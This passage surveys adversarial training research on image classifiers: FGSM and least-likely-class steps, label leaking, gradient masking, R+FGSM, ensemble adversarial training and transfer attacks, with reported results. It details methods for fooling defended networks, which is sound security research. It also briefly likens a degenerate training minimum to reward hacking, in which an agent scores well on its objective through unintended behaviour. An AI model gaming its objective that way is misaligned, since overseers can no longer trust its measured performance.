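For most of the work, they replaced FGSM with a variant they called "step l.l.", for least likely. Instead of raising the loss for the correct label, the variant lowers the loss for a chosen wrong label, the class y_LL to which the network gives the lowest probability on the clean image:

δ = −ε·sign(gradient of loss(θ, x, y_LL) with respect to x)

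The minus sign makes the wrong class more probable. Like FGSM, the attack needs one gradient and moves pixels by the full ε. Another variant, "step rnd.", chooses the target class at random.

The same researchers had introduced the least likely class as a target in July 2016, in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016), whose main experiment was to print adversarial images and photograph them with a phone. Many of ImageNet's 1,000 classes resemble each other, so an attack that only raises the loss may just change the prediction from one breed of sled dog to another. The least likely class is usually very different from the true one, so a successful attack that targets it might cause a dog to be classified as an airplane.

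Training on step l.l. images appeared to work very well. At ε = 16, the ordinary network classified 29.5% of these images correctly, and the adversarially trained network classified 73.9% correctly. Adversarial training reduced accuracy on clean images by 0.8 percentage points. A deeper version of the network lost slightly less clean accuracy and reached 74.4% under attack. Training with step l.l. alone also protected against every other single-step attack that Kurakin and colleagues tried. They recommended adversarial training as the most secure of the known defenses.

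Adversarial training had improved accuracy on clean images for MNIST but reduced it for ImageNet. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that adversarial training acts as a regularizer, which helps on small datasets, where networks tend to memorize their training images. Leading ImageNet models still made many mistakes on their training images, so constraining them further could reduce accuracy.

### Label leaking

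Kurakin and colleagues had another reason to avoid FGSM. After they trained Inception v3 on FGSM images, it classified FGSM images more accurately than clean ones. Its accuracy was 76.6% on clean images, 86.2% on FGSM images at ε = 2 and 88.7% at ε = 8. At ε = 8, the network classified at least 6,000 of the 50,000 validation images correctly only after FGSM had altered them.

They called the effect label leaking and defined it for individual images. An attack leaks an image's label if the network correctly classifies the adversarial version made with the true label but misclassifies the one made without it. If enough labels leak, the network is more accurate on adversarial images than on clean ones. This didn't happen in a network trained and tested with step l.l., which scored 77.3% on clean images and between 72.0% and 73.4% on adversarial ones. Other single-step attacks that use the true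 label also leaked, but less than FGSM. Iterative attacks did not leak, presumably because their perturbations are more varied and harder to predict.

The definition can detect leaks that the overall accuracy hides. Kurakin and colleagues found that the MNIST network from 2014 had also leaked labels, with the most leaks at ε = 0.3, 79 out of 10,000 labels. Nobody had noticed because the attack still caused far more errors than it prevented, so the network's error rate was higher on adversarial digits than on clean ones at every ε they listed. Leaking does not explain the main result of 2014, because without it the error rate on adversarial digits would have been less than one percentage point higher, while adversarial training had lowered it by more than 70 points.

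### How a perturbation can reveal the label

In logistic regression, the FGSM perturbation −yε·sign(w) reveals the label because it can take only two forms. Every image of class +1 receives −ε·sign(w), and every image of class −1 receives +ε·sign(w). Anyone who knows sign(w) can tell which one was added by multiplying each pixel by the matching entry of sign(w) and summing the results. The perturbation contributes −yεn to this sum, where n is the number of pixels. On an MNIST digit with ε = 0.25, that is −196 for class +1 and +196 for class −1. If the clean digit contributes 40, the total is −156 or +236, so the sign of the total reveals the label. This method works whenever the clean image contributes less than εn in either direction, even if the classifier can't recognize the digit.

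The linear model that produced the pattern cannot gain accuracy from it, because the perturbation always lowers the model's margin by ε‖w‖₁. Reversing the model's weights would not help, because FGSM uses the current weights and the perturbation would reverse too. A linear model's accuracy on its own FGSM images can therefore never exceed its accuracy on clean ones. A second linear model could gain accuracy from the first one's pattern if its weights pointed the other way.

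In a nonlinear network, this link breaks. FGSM uses the slope of the loss at the clean image, but the network's answer depends on its output a distance ε away, and training can shape the two separately. A small invented network is enough to show the effect. Let its score be s + h(t), where s depends on what the picture shows and t measures how strongly the pattern is present. A positive score means class +1. Clean images have t = 0, and an attacker can move t anywhere between −4 and +4. The function h is

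- t, when t lies between −1 and 1
- 4 − 3t, when t is above 1
- −4 − 3t, when t is below −1

Four ReLU units can compute h. Around t = 0 the score rises with t, so FGSM lowers t to −4 for an image of class +1. But h(−4) = 8, so the score goes up by 8. For example, the network misclassifies a clean class +1 image with s = −3, but after the attack the image has a score of 5 and is classified correctly. By symmetry, FGSM lowers the score of every class −1 image by 8. If s never exceeds 8 in absolute value, the network is correct on every FGSM image, however poor its accuracy on clean ones.

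This network is still easy to fool. An attacker who moves a class +1 image the other way, to t = +4, lowers its score by 8, because the image now carries the pattern that the network associates with class −1. Any network that uses perturbations to predict labels should be vulnerable in this way. *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2023) reports a direct test on networks that had abruptly lost their robustness to multi-step attacks during single-step training. When given FGSM examples made with random wrong labels, the networks predicted the label used in the attack more often than the 10% expected by chance with ten classes. The paper calls this "self-fitting" because the label information in the perturbation comes from attacking the network itself.

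In *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017) looked for the bend in the loss. They measured the correlation between the gradient at a clean image and the gradient at its FGSM version in CIFAR-10 networks trained with the 2016 recipe. For step sizes from 1 to 3 out of 255, the average correlation was slightly negative. An attacker who continues in the original direction from there lowers the loss, as in the invented network beyond t = −1. Na and colleagues therefore consider label leaking a natural result of single-step training, even if the network never saw perturbations made from the true label.

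Mądry and colleagues described the cause more generally as overfitting. FGSM produces a very restricted set of adversarial examples, and a network can learn to handle that set without learning anything about the rest of the ε ball.

### Removing the leak

To prevent label leaking, Kurakin and colleagues constructed adversarial examples without the true label. The perturbation in step l.l. depends only on the clean image and the network's weights, so it can't contain information about the label that the clean image lacks. FGSM also uses the true label, so its perturbation can reveal that label.

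For testing, they recommended replacing the true label in FGSM with the class that the network considers most likely. As a training method, this replacement turned out to be almost useless. In a comparison after 90,000 updates, with FGSM at ε = 16 as the test, the scores were:

| Images used for training | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on FGSM images |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 76.8% | 36.7% |
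| FGSM with the true label | 74.9% | 83.2% |
| FGSM with the predicted label | 76.4% | 40.0% |
| Step toward a random class | 76.4% | 72.5% |
| Step toward the least likely class | 76.3% | 72.2% |
| Random noise of ±ε per pixel | 76.5% | 32.7% |

The result for the predicted label is surprising because the network correctly classifies about three-quarters of clean images, and for those the perturbation is the same whether the attacker uses the predicted or the true label. Leaking inflates the 83.2% in the second row, so the two targeted steps were the best choices left.

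*Gray-box Adversarial Training* (2018) compares the three attacks on an ordinarily trained network and finds that FGSM does more damage than a step toward the least likely class (step l.l.) or a random class. Avoiding label leaking with either alternative therefore means training on weaker examples, so the paper returns to FGSM. Avoiding FGSM in training also does not always prevent label leaking. Na and colleagues trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10 with step l.l. images only, and it scored 92.3% on clean images and 95.2% on FGSM images at ε = 16. The training attack did not use the true labels, but the gradients at step l.l. and FGSM images are similar, so a network that learns to curve its loss along one direction tends to do so along the other.

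### The iterative attacks

Even where label leaking had been eliminated, the network was not robust. Kurakin and colleagues found this using two attacks from their July paper, both of which recompute the gradient at each step.

The basic iterative method is FGSM in small steps. The attacker starts with the clean image, computes the gradient of the loss for the true label, and changes every pixel by 1 (out of 255) in the direction that raises the loss. If any pixel is now more than ε from its original value, or outside the range from 0 to 255, the attacker moves it back to the limit. The next step repeats this with a new gradient, computed at the altered image:

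xₙ₊₁ = clip(xₙ + 1·sign(gradient of loss(θ, xₙ, y) at xₙ))

The number of steps is the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which is 20 at ε = 16. With that ε, a pixel that starts at 100 may end anywhere from 84 to 116. If its gradient keeps the same sign, the pixel reaches the limit after 16 steps and stays there, so it ends at the same value as under FGSM. If the sign changes on the way, the pixel reverses direction, whereas FGSM would have moved it to the limit in one step. The iterative least-likely-class method ("iter. l.l.") follows the same procedure but lowers the loss for the class that is least likely given the clean image, and this class stays fixed throughout.

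The top-1 accuracies on ImageNet were:

| Attack | Training | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step l.l. | Ordinary | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| Step l.l. | Adversarial | 73.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
| Iter. l.l. | Ordinary | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Iter. l.l. | Adversarial | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| Basic iterative | Ordinary | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
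| Basic iterative | Adversarial | 30.0% | 25.2% | 23.5% | 23.2% |

Adversarial training raised accuracy at ε = 16 by 44 percentage points against the single-step attack, but by less than one point against the iterative version of the same attack. Against the basic iterative method, the trained network did slightly worse than the ordinary one at every ε. Robust accuracy can't be higher than the network's lowest accuracy under any permitted attack. The other iterative attack, which has the same pixel limits, left only 1.5%, so the 23.2% accuracy against the basic iterative method is not a sign of remaining robustness.

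At ε = 2, the iterative attack took only two or three steps and changed no pixel by more than the single-step attack did, but it reduced the trained network's accuracy from 73.5% to 29.1%.

The single-step results alone were a warning sign, because the trained network's accuracy rose from 73.5% at ε = 2 to 74.5% at ε = 8. An attacker with the larger budget can always use the smaller perturbation, so a good attack never becomes less effective as ε grows, and rising accuracy means the attack is overshooting.

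At ε = 16, the iterative attack lowered the ordinary network's accuracy 29 points further than the single step did, so the linear approximation was already missing some adversarial examples. For the adversarially trained network, the difference was 72 points. Training on single-step examples had made the network's loss less like the linear approximation that the single step relies on. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) attributes the apparent robustness mainly to gradient masking, meaning that adversarial examples still exist but the gradients no longer lead to them.

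The failure was less complete on simpler images, where single-step training gave some protection on digits and against very small changes to photographs. Na and colleagues applied the recipe to a 20-layer network on MNIST and tested it at ε = 0.3. It scored 60.2% under the basic iterative method, while an ordinary network scored zero. On CIFAR-10, their 110-layer network scored 59.4% at ε = 2 but only 9.2% at ε = 4.

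### Larger networks, other units and iterative training

Kurakin and colleagues tried several ways to close the gap. In one experiment, they varied the number of filters in every convolutional layer from half to twice the usual number. They then divided each network's accuracy under attack by its accuracy on clean images. For adversarially trained networks, this ratio rose with width, and it approached 1 against single-step attacks when the width was doubled. The trend was weaker against iterative attacks, with some exceptions, and the ratio did not come close to 1 for any network.

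They also tested the linearity hypothesis by replacing the ReLU units. One replacement was a unit whose output rises at first and then falls back toward zero as its input grows. In its most strongly curved form, it raised accuracy under iter. l.l. at ε = 4 from 8.0% to 25.8%. At ε = 16, that accuracy rose only from 1.6% to 2.4%, and accuracy under the basic iterative method fell from 21.0% to 15.2%. The network also lost 2 points of accuracy on clean images and 10 under step l.l. More curvature in the units made attacks somewhat harder at small budgets, but it was not an adequate defense.

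Kurakin and colleagues tried the obvious remedy, training on iterative examples, but the network did not become robust and lost significant accuracy on clean images. The training also took more computation, since an iterative attack at ε = 16 needs 20 gradients per image and step l.l. needs one. They suggested that resisting such a large class of inputs might need much larger models. The following year, Mądry and colleagues made multi-step training work on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using random starting points and larger networks. Progress on ImageNet was slower. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) trained Inception v3 on a mixture of clean images and multi-step examples, using 53 graphics cards for about six days, and raised accuracy under the strongest of their white-box attacks from 1.5% to 3.9%.

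### The case for black-box safety

Kurakin and colleagues still found some protection for networks whose weights an attacker could not obtain. They took four normally trained networks: two copies of Inception v3 with different random starting weights, a third with a different type of hidden unit, and the newer Inception v4. With each attack at ε = 16, they altered 1,000 images to fool one network, kept those that changed its answer from right to wrong, and counted how many also fooled another network. FGSM examples transferred in 47% to 59% of cases, basic iterative examples in 30% to 46%, and iter. l.l. examples in 9% to 15%.

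The attacks that worked best against the network they were computed on thus transferred worst to other networks. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that iterative methods overfit to that network's weights. They reasoned that a black-box attacker would do best with single-step examples, which adversarially trained networks already resisted. They concluded that the poor transfer of iterative examples "provides indirect robustness against black box adversarial attacks".

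Part of the difference came from how the transfer rate is calculated. It covers only examples that fooled the first network, and the basic iterative method fools that network more often than FGSM does. The two attacks' error rates on all 1,000 altered images were much closer. Between the two copies of Inception v3, for example, FGSM images caused an error rate of 52% and basic iterative images 50% or 51%. Only iter. l.l. remained clearly weaker, at 32% to 35%.

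A more serious limitation is that none of the four networks was adversarially trained, so the experiment did not measure how well any attack transfers to one that was. Later transfer attacks refuted the inference, and Kannan and colleagues concluded that attackers can break single-step adversarial training on ImageNet in the black-box setting too.

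## How single-step training learns to mislead the attack, May 2017

In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) showed that single-step examples computed on one network threaten another whose weights are secret. Half a year earlier, Kurakin and colleagues had argued that adversarial training protected networks against such black-box attacks. The transferred examples fooled the single-step-trained ImageNet classifier more often than examples computed on the classifier itself, although an attacker who has the weights should do better. Tramèr and colleagues traced the problem to the training objective, which a network can satisfy without becoming robust.

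### Two ways to reach a low training loss

If we leave out the clean images, training on FGSM examples minimizes the average of loss(θ, x + ε·sign(g), y), where g is the gradient of the loss at the clean image x.

Tramèr and colleagues pointed out that, for a sufficiently flexible network, this objective has at least two very different global minima. At the robust minimum, no allowed perturbation causes a high loss, so the loss at the FGSM example is low for the same reason as everywhere else in the ε ball:

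loss at the FGSM example ≈ maximum loss in the ε ball ≈ 0

At the degenerate minimum, the ball still contains high-loss images, but the loss is curved so that the single step misses them:

loss at the FGSM example ≪ maximum loss in the ε ball

An undefended network would also achieve a low single-step training objective if its gradients at the training images pointed in harmless directions. The objective would be as low as a robust network's, so minimizing it doesn't favor the robust network.

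The degenerate minimum exists because the weights θ determine both how the network classifies the altered image and, through g, which altered image the attack produces. Training can therefore lower the loss by making the network better at classifying difficult images or by making the attack produce easier ones. An exact inner maximization would rule out the second, because it would find the new worst perturbation after every change in the weights, but FGSM only follows the gradient at the clean image and can miss that perturbation.

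Gradient descent can reach the degenerate minimum even though each update treats the FGSM example as a fixed image, without accounting for how the weights influence the attack. Training on that image may lower the loss throughout the neighborhood, or only near the corner of the ε ball where the image lies. If only the corner changes and the gradient at the clean image keeps its signs, the next FGSM example lands on the same corner, where the loss is now low. From then on, the adversarial part of the objective is close to zero and has little effect on later updates. Tramèr and colleagues saw nothing in the objective that would move a network out of this state. They compared it to reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on its formal objective through behavior its designer did not intend.

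### A one-dimensional example

A picture with a single pixel is enough to show the effect. Suppose that changing the pixel by δ gives the loss

L(δ) = 1 + sin(πδ/ε), for δ between −ε and ε

For the clean image, at δ = 0, the loss is 1 and its slope is π/ε, so a linear approximation predicts a loss of 1 + π, or about 4.1, at δ = ε. The slope is positive, so FGSM moves the pixel up by the full ε. But sin π = 0, so the loss at δ = ε is 1, the same as before the attack. The maximum loss is 2, at δ = ε/2, halfway along the FGSM step.

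A step of ε/2 would have reached the maximum. Two steps of ε/4 would also have reached it, because the slope at ε/4 is still positive. Further steps would not have moved the input, because the slope at ε/2 is zero.

Training on the clean image and the FGSM example evaluates the loss only at δ = 0 and δ = ε, so the objective never includes the peak between them. Testing the network with FGSM then shows no damage from the attack. The gradient at the clean image also looks normal, because it is large and correctly gives the direction in which the loss first rises.

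### Gradient masking

The degenerate minimum is a form of gradient masking, in which a network's gradients no longer lead to its adversarial examples. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes three forms. The network may not be differentiable, its gradient may be zero almost everywhere, or its gradient may point away from the decision boundary, the surface where the predicted class changes. In all three cases the boundary hardly moves, so an attacker can often still cross it using another network's gradients.

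Some defenses mask gradients by design, for example by replacing smooth hidden units with hard thresholds. Others mask them because the gradient computation becomes numerically unstable. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of defensive distillation, which trains a network on another network's output probabilities. Adversarial training masks gradients as an unintended result of the optimization.

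*Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* (2021) checks its own defense for masking with a list from Athalye and colleagues (2018). Five results would be suspicious:

- single-step attacks succeed more often than iterative ones
- black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box ones
- attacks with an unlimited budget fail on some images
- random sampling in the ε ball finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed
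- a larger ε does not make the attack more successful

The 2016 ImageNet network shows at least two of these signs. Its accuracy under the single-step attack rose slightly between ε = 2 and ε = 8, and black-box examples fooled it more often than white-box examples made the same way. The network passes the test that compares single-step and iterative attacks, because iterative attacks were far more successful. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) therefore counts a large gap between single-step and stronger attacks as another warning sign, since such a gap means the gradient at the clean image is of little use. The paper reports masking in networks trained on FGSM or least-likely-class steps at ε = 16/255, but not in networks trained on PGD examples.

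Masking develops during training. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) compares the losses that FGSM and PGD reach while a large residual network trains on CIFAR-10 with FGSM examples. Early in training, the two attacks raise the loss by similar amounts, so FGSM is a reasonable substitute for the full inner maximization. Later, the PGD loss is much higher than the FGSM loss. When the network trains on PGD examples instead, the two losses stay close until the end.

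### Measuring the curvature on ImageNet

Tramèr and colleagues looked for the degenerate minimum in the adversarially trained Inception v3 network from 2016, whose training attack was a single step toward the least likely class (step l.l.). For 1,000 random test images, they compared the loss after that step with the highest loss that an iterative attack could find. On average, the single step reached 19% of the best-known loss on an ordinary Inception v3, but only 7% on the adversarially trained version. A lower percentage means a weaker attack, although the paper confusingly describes the first result as getting "within 19%" of the optimum. The true maximum loss may be higher than the iterative attack found, which would make the real percentages lower still.

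The researchers also trained Inception-ResNet v2, a larger Google network, with the same recipe. There the share fell from 17% to 8%.

Next they measured the cosine of the angle between the single-step and multi-step perturbations, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. In a perfectly linear network the two attacks would agree. The average cosine was 0.13 for the ordinary Inception v3 and 0.02 after adversarial training. A cosine of 0.13 is far above chance, because Inception v3 takes in about 268,000 pixel values and two random directions in a space that large typically have a cosine of about 0.002. The ordinary network's gradient therefore contained information about the direction of the multi-step perturbation, and adversarial training removed most of it.

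The average length of the gradient rose from 0.10 to 0.17, which rules out a flat loss surface as the explanation. A flat surface could have produced similar results, since a gradient close to zero tells an attacker little about which way to step. Instead, the loss had become steeper at the clean images, but the steep part didn't extend far enough for a full step to raise the loss much.

Tramèr and colleagues plotted the loss as they moved an image in two directions at once, along the trained network's own gradient and along a different network's gradient. Very close to the image, the loss rose sharply along the network's own gradient. Over the full budget, it hardly changed in that direction, while moving along the other network's gradient led to a misclassified image. This pattern explains why single-step attacks sometimes work better with a smaller ε.

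### Weak examples, not just a resistant network

Examples made on the adversarially trained network were also less effective against other networks. An ordinary Inception v3 misclassified 43.8% of single-step examples made on Inception v4, but 36.4% of those made on the adversarially trained Inception v3, even though the latter shared its design. Since the ordinary network already misclassified 22.0% of clean images, the examples from the trained network added about a third fewer errors.

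The difference was larger on MNIST. FGSM examples from an ordinary convolutional network caused a second network to misclassify 50.7% of digits, but the rate was only 25.4% when the first network had been adversarially trained. The perturbations often traced the shape of the digit and merely made it fainter.

Training had changed the perturbations the attack produced as well as how the network responded to them. The perturbations computed on the trained network had become easy for every network tested, including those that had never trained on them. This helps to rule out the idea that the network had only memorized what its training attack looks like, because the perturbations could then have stayed strong and the other networks would still have made many mistakes.

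Label leaking also differs from the degenerate minimum because it requires a perturbation that reveals the label. The degenerate minimum requires only a perturbation that does little harm, so the ImageNet network could come close to it even though step l.l. doesn't use the true label.

The two effects can still occur together. In one MNIST test, Tramèr and colleagues raised ε to 1, so that the sign of the gradient replaced the original picture. The adversarially trained network still classified 43% of these images correctly, compared with about 10% for guessing. They computed the gradients from the network's predicted label instead of the true one, so the pattern could not have leaked a label that the network did not already predict. But the pattern contained enough of the digit's shape for the network to recognize the digit.

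### Attacking with another network's gradients

If gradient masking explains the apparent robustness, an attacker should do better with gradients from a network that doesn't mask them. At ε = 16, the adversarially trained Inception v3 misclassified 26.6% of step l.l. examples computed from its own gradients and about 36% of those transferred from ordinary networks, including Inception v4.

A white-box attacker could also train a separate network and transfer examples from it, so a white-box attack that does worse than a transferred one fails to find adversarial examples that exist.

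The transferred examples also show that single-step training provided some black-box robustness, but far less than its white-box results suggested. On clean images, both the ordinary and the adversarially trained Inception v3 had an error rate of 22%. A white-box step raised the ordinary network's error by 48 percentage points and the trained network's by only 5, an apparent reduction of nine-tenths. Examples transferred from Inception v4 raised the ordinary network's error by 22 points and the trained network's by about 14, a reduction of only a third.

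### A random step before the gradient

Tramèr and colleagues then designed a white-box attack that still needs only one gradient. If the misleading curvature is confined to a small area around each image, the attacker can leave that area before computing the gradient. Their attack, R+FGSM, first moves every pixel up or down by α at random and then uses the rest of the budget for a gradient step:

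x′ = x + α·(random sign for each pixel)

adversarial example = x′ + (ε − α)·sign(gradient of the loss at x′)

The two moves together change no pixel by more than ε. R+Step-LL is the version that steps toward the least likely class.

In the sine example with α = ε/4, the random move leads to either ε/4 or −ε/4. The slope is positive at both points, so the attacker adds 3ε/4. Starting from ε/4, this ends at ε, where the loss is 1. Starting from −ε/4, it ends at ε/2, where the loss is at its maximum. Half the attempts therefore succeed, while FGSM from the clean image always fails.

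On ImageNet, with ε = 16 and α = 8, R+Step-LL raised the error rate of the adversarially trained Inception v3 from 26.6% to 64.8%. A two-step iterative attack, which needs twice as many gradients, raised it to 58.3%. The two-step attack computes its first gradient at the clean image, where the gradient is least useful. Random noise alone does little damage, so using half the perturbation budget on it would be wasteful if the loss were linear.

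The random step also strengthened the attack on ordinary networks, raising the error rate of Inception v3 from about 70% to 80%. Tramèr and colleagues noted that the loss near an image is therefore somewhat misleading even without adversarial training, but adversarial training makes the problem much worse.

A shorter FGSM step cannot explain the improvement, because FGSM with a budget of only ε − α was less effective than FGSM with the full ε on every network. The sine example is too simple to show this, since a half-length step finds its maximum. In the real networks, the adversarial examples that the single step misses must lie mostly in other directions, and the gradient at a nearby random point is better for finding them.

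R+Step-LL examples transferred less well than plain step l.l. examples. The adversarially trained Inception v3 misclassified 31.4% of the R+Step-LL examples made on Inception v4, about 5 points less than without the random step. When Tramèr and colleagues used R+Step-LL for both white-box and transferred attacks, the white-box attacks were always stronger, as expected.

They repeated the tests on MNIST with several kinds of network, training each on FGSM examples with ε = 0.3 and using predicted labels to avoid label leaking:

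| Network | Share of best-known loss reached by FGSM, before → after training | Error under FGSM | Error under R+FGSM | Highest error under transferred FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, ReLU units | 17% → 0% | 2.2% | 14.8% | 10.7% |
| Convolutional, tanh and ReLU units | 25% → 0% | 3.7% | 17.1% | 29.3% |
| Convolutional, with input dropout | 25% → 8% | 11.6% | 11.1% | 8.9% |
| Same network without input dropout | 23% → 1% | 4.3% | 40.6% | 17.9% |
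| Fully connected | 49% → 16% | 25.5% | 47.5% | 32.1% |

The last three columns are for the adversarially trained networks. The network without input dropout is among the most robust against FGSM, but R+FGSM fools it ten times as often as FGSM does.

Input dropout randomly removes some pixels during training, so the network computes its training attacks on different versions of each image. This seems to have prevented most of the masking in that network, although it also slowed training. Dropout helped the other MNIST networks only marginally, and earlier work had found that it significantly reduces accuracy on ImageNet, so Tramèr and colleagues didn't use it there. They thought the fully connected network had a higher share because it is close to linear, which leaves less room for the degenerate solution. That network was still the least accurate of the five under attack.

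An obvious remedy was to train on R+FGSM examples. In the first version of their paper, Tramèr and colleagues reported that this training had not made an MNIST network more robust, even to R+FGSM. In the published version, a network trained this way classified more than 90% of R+FGSM examples correctly, but its accuracy under PGD was only 18.0%. The small random step thus made FGSM a better test but not a sufficient attack to train on. In 2020, other researchers got better results with a different random start and step size.

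### Ensemble adversarial training

Their remedy, ensemble adversarial training, takes some of the adversarial examples from other, pre-trained networks whose weights stay fixed. The network in training can't make these examples easier by changing its gradients, so it can lower the loss on them only by classifying them correctly. Because adversarial examples transfer between networks, these examples should also be reasonable approximations of the worst perturbations for the network in training.

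The source of the examples alternates from batch to batch between the network in training and the fixed networks. This can take less computation than ordinary single-step training, because the developer can compute the fixed networks' examples once and store them. With three fixed networks, only one batch in four needs an additional gradient for the attack. But the ImageNet networks needed more training. The Inception v3 versions took about 280 passes through the data, compared with 187 for the 2016 network.

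Tramèr and colleagues argued that the protection should extend to unfamiliar attacks, using a result from domain adaptation, the study of how a model trained on some kinds of data performs on another kind. They bounded the gap between the loss on the training attacks and the loss on a future attack by two quantities. One depends on how much data there is and how flexible the network is, and the other on how much the future attack differs from the training attacks. Roughly, that difference is small if networks that are more robust to the training attacks are also more robust to the new one. The bound therefore guarantees little against attacks much stronger than those used in training.

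On ImageNet at ε = 16, the error rates under step l.l. were:

| Network | Training | Clean images | White-box attack | Transferred from Inception v4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | Ordinary | 22% | 70% | 44% |
| Inception v3 | Single-step | 22% | 27% | 36% |
| Inception v3 | Ensemble, two fixed networks | 24% | 30% | 30% |
| Inception v3 | Ensemble, three fixed networks | 24% | 43% | 30% |
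| Inception-ResNet v2 | Ordinary | 20% | 51% | 38% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | Ensemble, two fixed networks | 20% | 26% | 25% |

Inception v4 was not among the fixed networks, so its examples were new to all the trained networks. After ensemble training, transferred examples were no longer clearly more effective than white-box ones, so this sign of gradient masking had disappeared. In two of the ensemble-trained networks, the single-step attack reached 13% and 18% of the best-known loss, compared with 7% and 8% after ordinary single-step training.

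Across a wider range of transferred attacks, the highest error rate on Inception v3 fell from 40.8% with single-step training to 33.4% with ensemble training, but accuracy on clean images dropped by about two percentage points. With three fixed networks, Inception v3 also trained less often on its own adversarial examples, and its error under the white-box single-step attack rose to 43%.

The results on MNIST were mixed. For the convolutional network with tanh units, three fixed networks halved the highest black-box error, from 29.3% to 14.5%. For the fully connected network, three fixed networks lowered this error only from 32.5% to 29.8%, and a single one raised it to 38.6%.

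Ensemble training did not protect against stronger white-box attacks. The ensemble-trained network's error rates under iterative attacks and R+Step-LL were similar to those of the single-step-trained network. Tramèr and colleagues accepted this limitation, arguing that developers can often keep a network's weights secret and that black-box security was a more realistic goal at ImageNet scale.

### The 2017 contest and later transfer attacks

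Google Brain organized a public contest that year for NIPS, a machine learning conference. Participants submitted attacks and defenses, and the organizers ran every attack against every defense. They used images similar to those in ImageNet, with ε between 4 and 16. A defense earned a point for each altered image it classified correctly. The ensemble-trained Inception-ResNet v2 won the first development round with a score of 95.3%.

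Tramèr and colleagues then released the network publicly, and many of the leading teams built their defenses on it. Attackers could now use its gradients too, so its result in the final round was no longer a pure black-box test. The network served as a baseline in that round and came 56th of 107 defenses. According to the contest report by Kurakin and colleagues, it classified 77.3% of the altered images correctly on average, but only 1.9% under the attack that worked best against it. The winning defense averaged 95.3% but fell to 11.8% in its worst case, so high average scores were poor evidence of security.

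The winning attack came from Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*. To keep iterative examples from overfitting to the network they are made on, they stepped in the direction of a running total of the gradients:

new total = μ·old total + current gradient / (sum of its absolute entries)

With μ = 1, the total weights all the gradients so far equally, so small irregularities in one network's loss don't change the attack's direction. Examples made on Inception v3 fooled Inception v4 in 28.2% of cases with FGSM, 22.8% with the basic iterative method and 48.8% with momentum.

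Dong and colleagues also attacked several networks at once by averaging their outputs before the softmax, since a perturbation that fools all of them is more likely to fool another. To test the three ensemble-trained ImageNet networks, they held out each in turn and made adversarial examples on six others. These examples fooled the two Inception v3 versions 37.6% and 40.3% of the time and Inception-ResNet v2 23.3%, compared with 15.4%, 15.0% and 6.4% for FGSM. The attackers had an advantage because the six source networks always included the other two ensemble-trained ones.

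Later attacks did not need that advantage. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) computes gradients on randomly transformed copies of the image. Its attack averaged a 73.0% success rate against the top contest defenses and the official baselines, compared with 66.4% for the winning attack. *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) combines gradients from shifted copies and reports an average success rate of 82% against eight defenses, using only ordinarily trained source networks.

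Wu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Skip Connections Matter*, exploited the structure of residual networks. Each block adds a correction f(z) to its input z, so the gradient is multiplied by 1 + f′(z) as it passes back through the block. The 1 comes from the skip connection, which carries the input past the correction unchanged. Their attack multiplies f′(z) by a factor below 1, which gives more weight to the skip connections. Examples made this way on a 201-layer source network fooled an ordinary Inception v3 65% of the time, up from 36%.

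In a note added to their paper in April 2020, Tramèr and colleagues reported that this attack reduced the accuracy of their most robust ImageNet network to 22% at ε = 16, compared with about 75% under single-step examples from Inception v4. They said ensemble training still improved robustness to the newer attacks, but considered multi-step training better in both white-box and black-box settings.

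By 2021, attacks could overcome most of the protection. *Direction-Aggregated Attack for Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2021) reports an average success rate of 94.6% against the three ensemble-trained networks, using examples made on four ordinarily trained networks. *Improving Adversarial Transferability with Neighbourhood Gradient Information* (2024) reports success rates of 92.8% to 98.5% against adversarially trained networks.

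Researchers still use the three networks as test targets, for example in *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks by an Input Transpose* (2025). *RobustBlack* (2024) criticizes the wider practice of testing new black-box attacks mainly on weak defenses, because conclusions about which attacks transfer best do not hold for more robust networks.

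## Why training on multi-step attacks worked, from June 2017

Ensemble adversarial training still used single-step attacks, but with gradients from other networks. A month later, in June 2017, Mądry and colleagues returned to the network's own gradients but took several steps for each image. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, their networks kept much of their accuracy under white-box iterative attacks, which had defeated single-step training.

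### Projected gradient descent

Mądry and colleagues started from the min-max objective of 2015, in which training minimizes the highest loss in the ε ball. Huang's and Shaham's groups had only estimated that maximum with a linear approximation. Mądry and colleagues wanted the maximum itself, because a value close to zero would guarantee that every image in the ball has a low loss. No attack within the budget, including those not yet invented, could then change the label.

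To approximate the maximum, they used projected gradient descent (PGD), which works on one image as follows:

1. Add a random amount between −ε and +ε to each pixel.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss for the true label at the current image.
3. Move every pixel by a small amount α, up or down according to the sign of its gradient.
4. If a pixel is now more than ε from its original value, move it back to the limit. This is the projection.
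5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times and train on the final image.

Apart from the random start, this is the basic iterative method of 2016. On CIFAR-10, with ε = 8 (out of 255), the attack took seven steps of size 2. A pixel that starts at its original value can reach the limit in four steps, and one that starts at −8 can reach +6 in all seven. On MNIST, with ε = 0.3, the attack took 40 steps of size 0.01. The network trained only on the resulting images.

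### Many maxima with nearly the same loss

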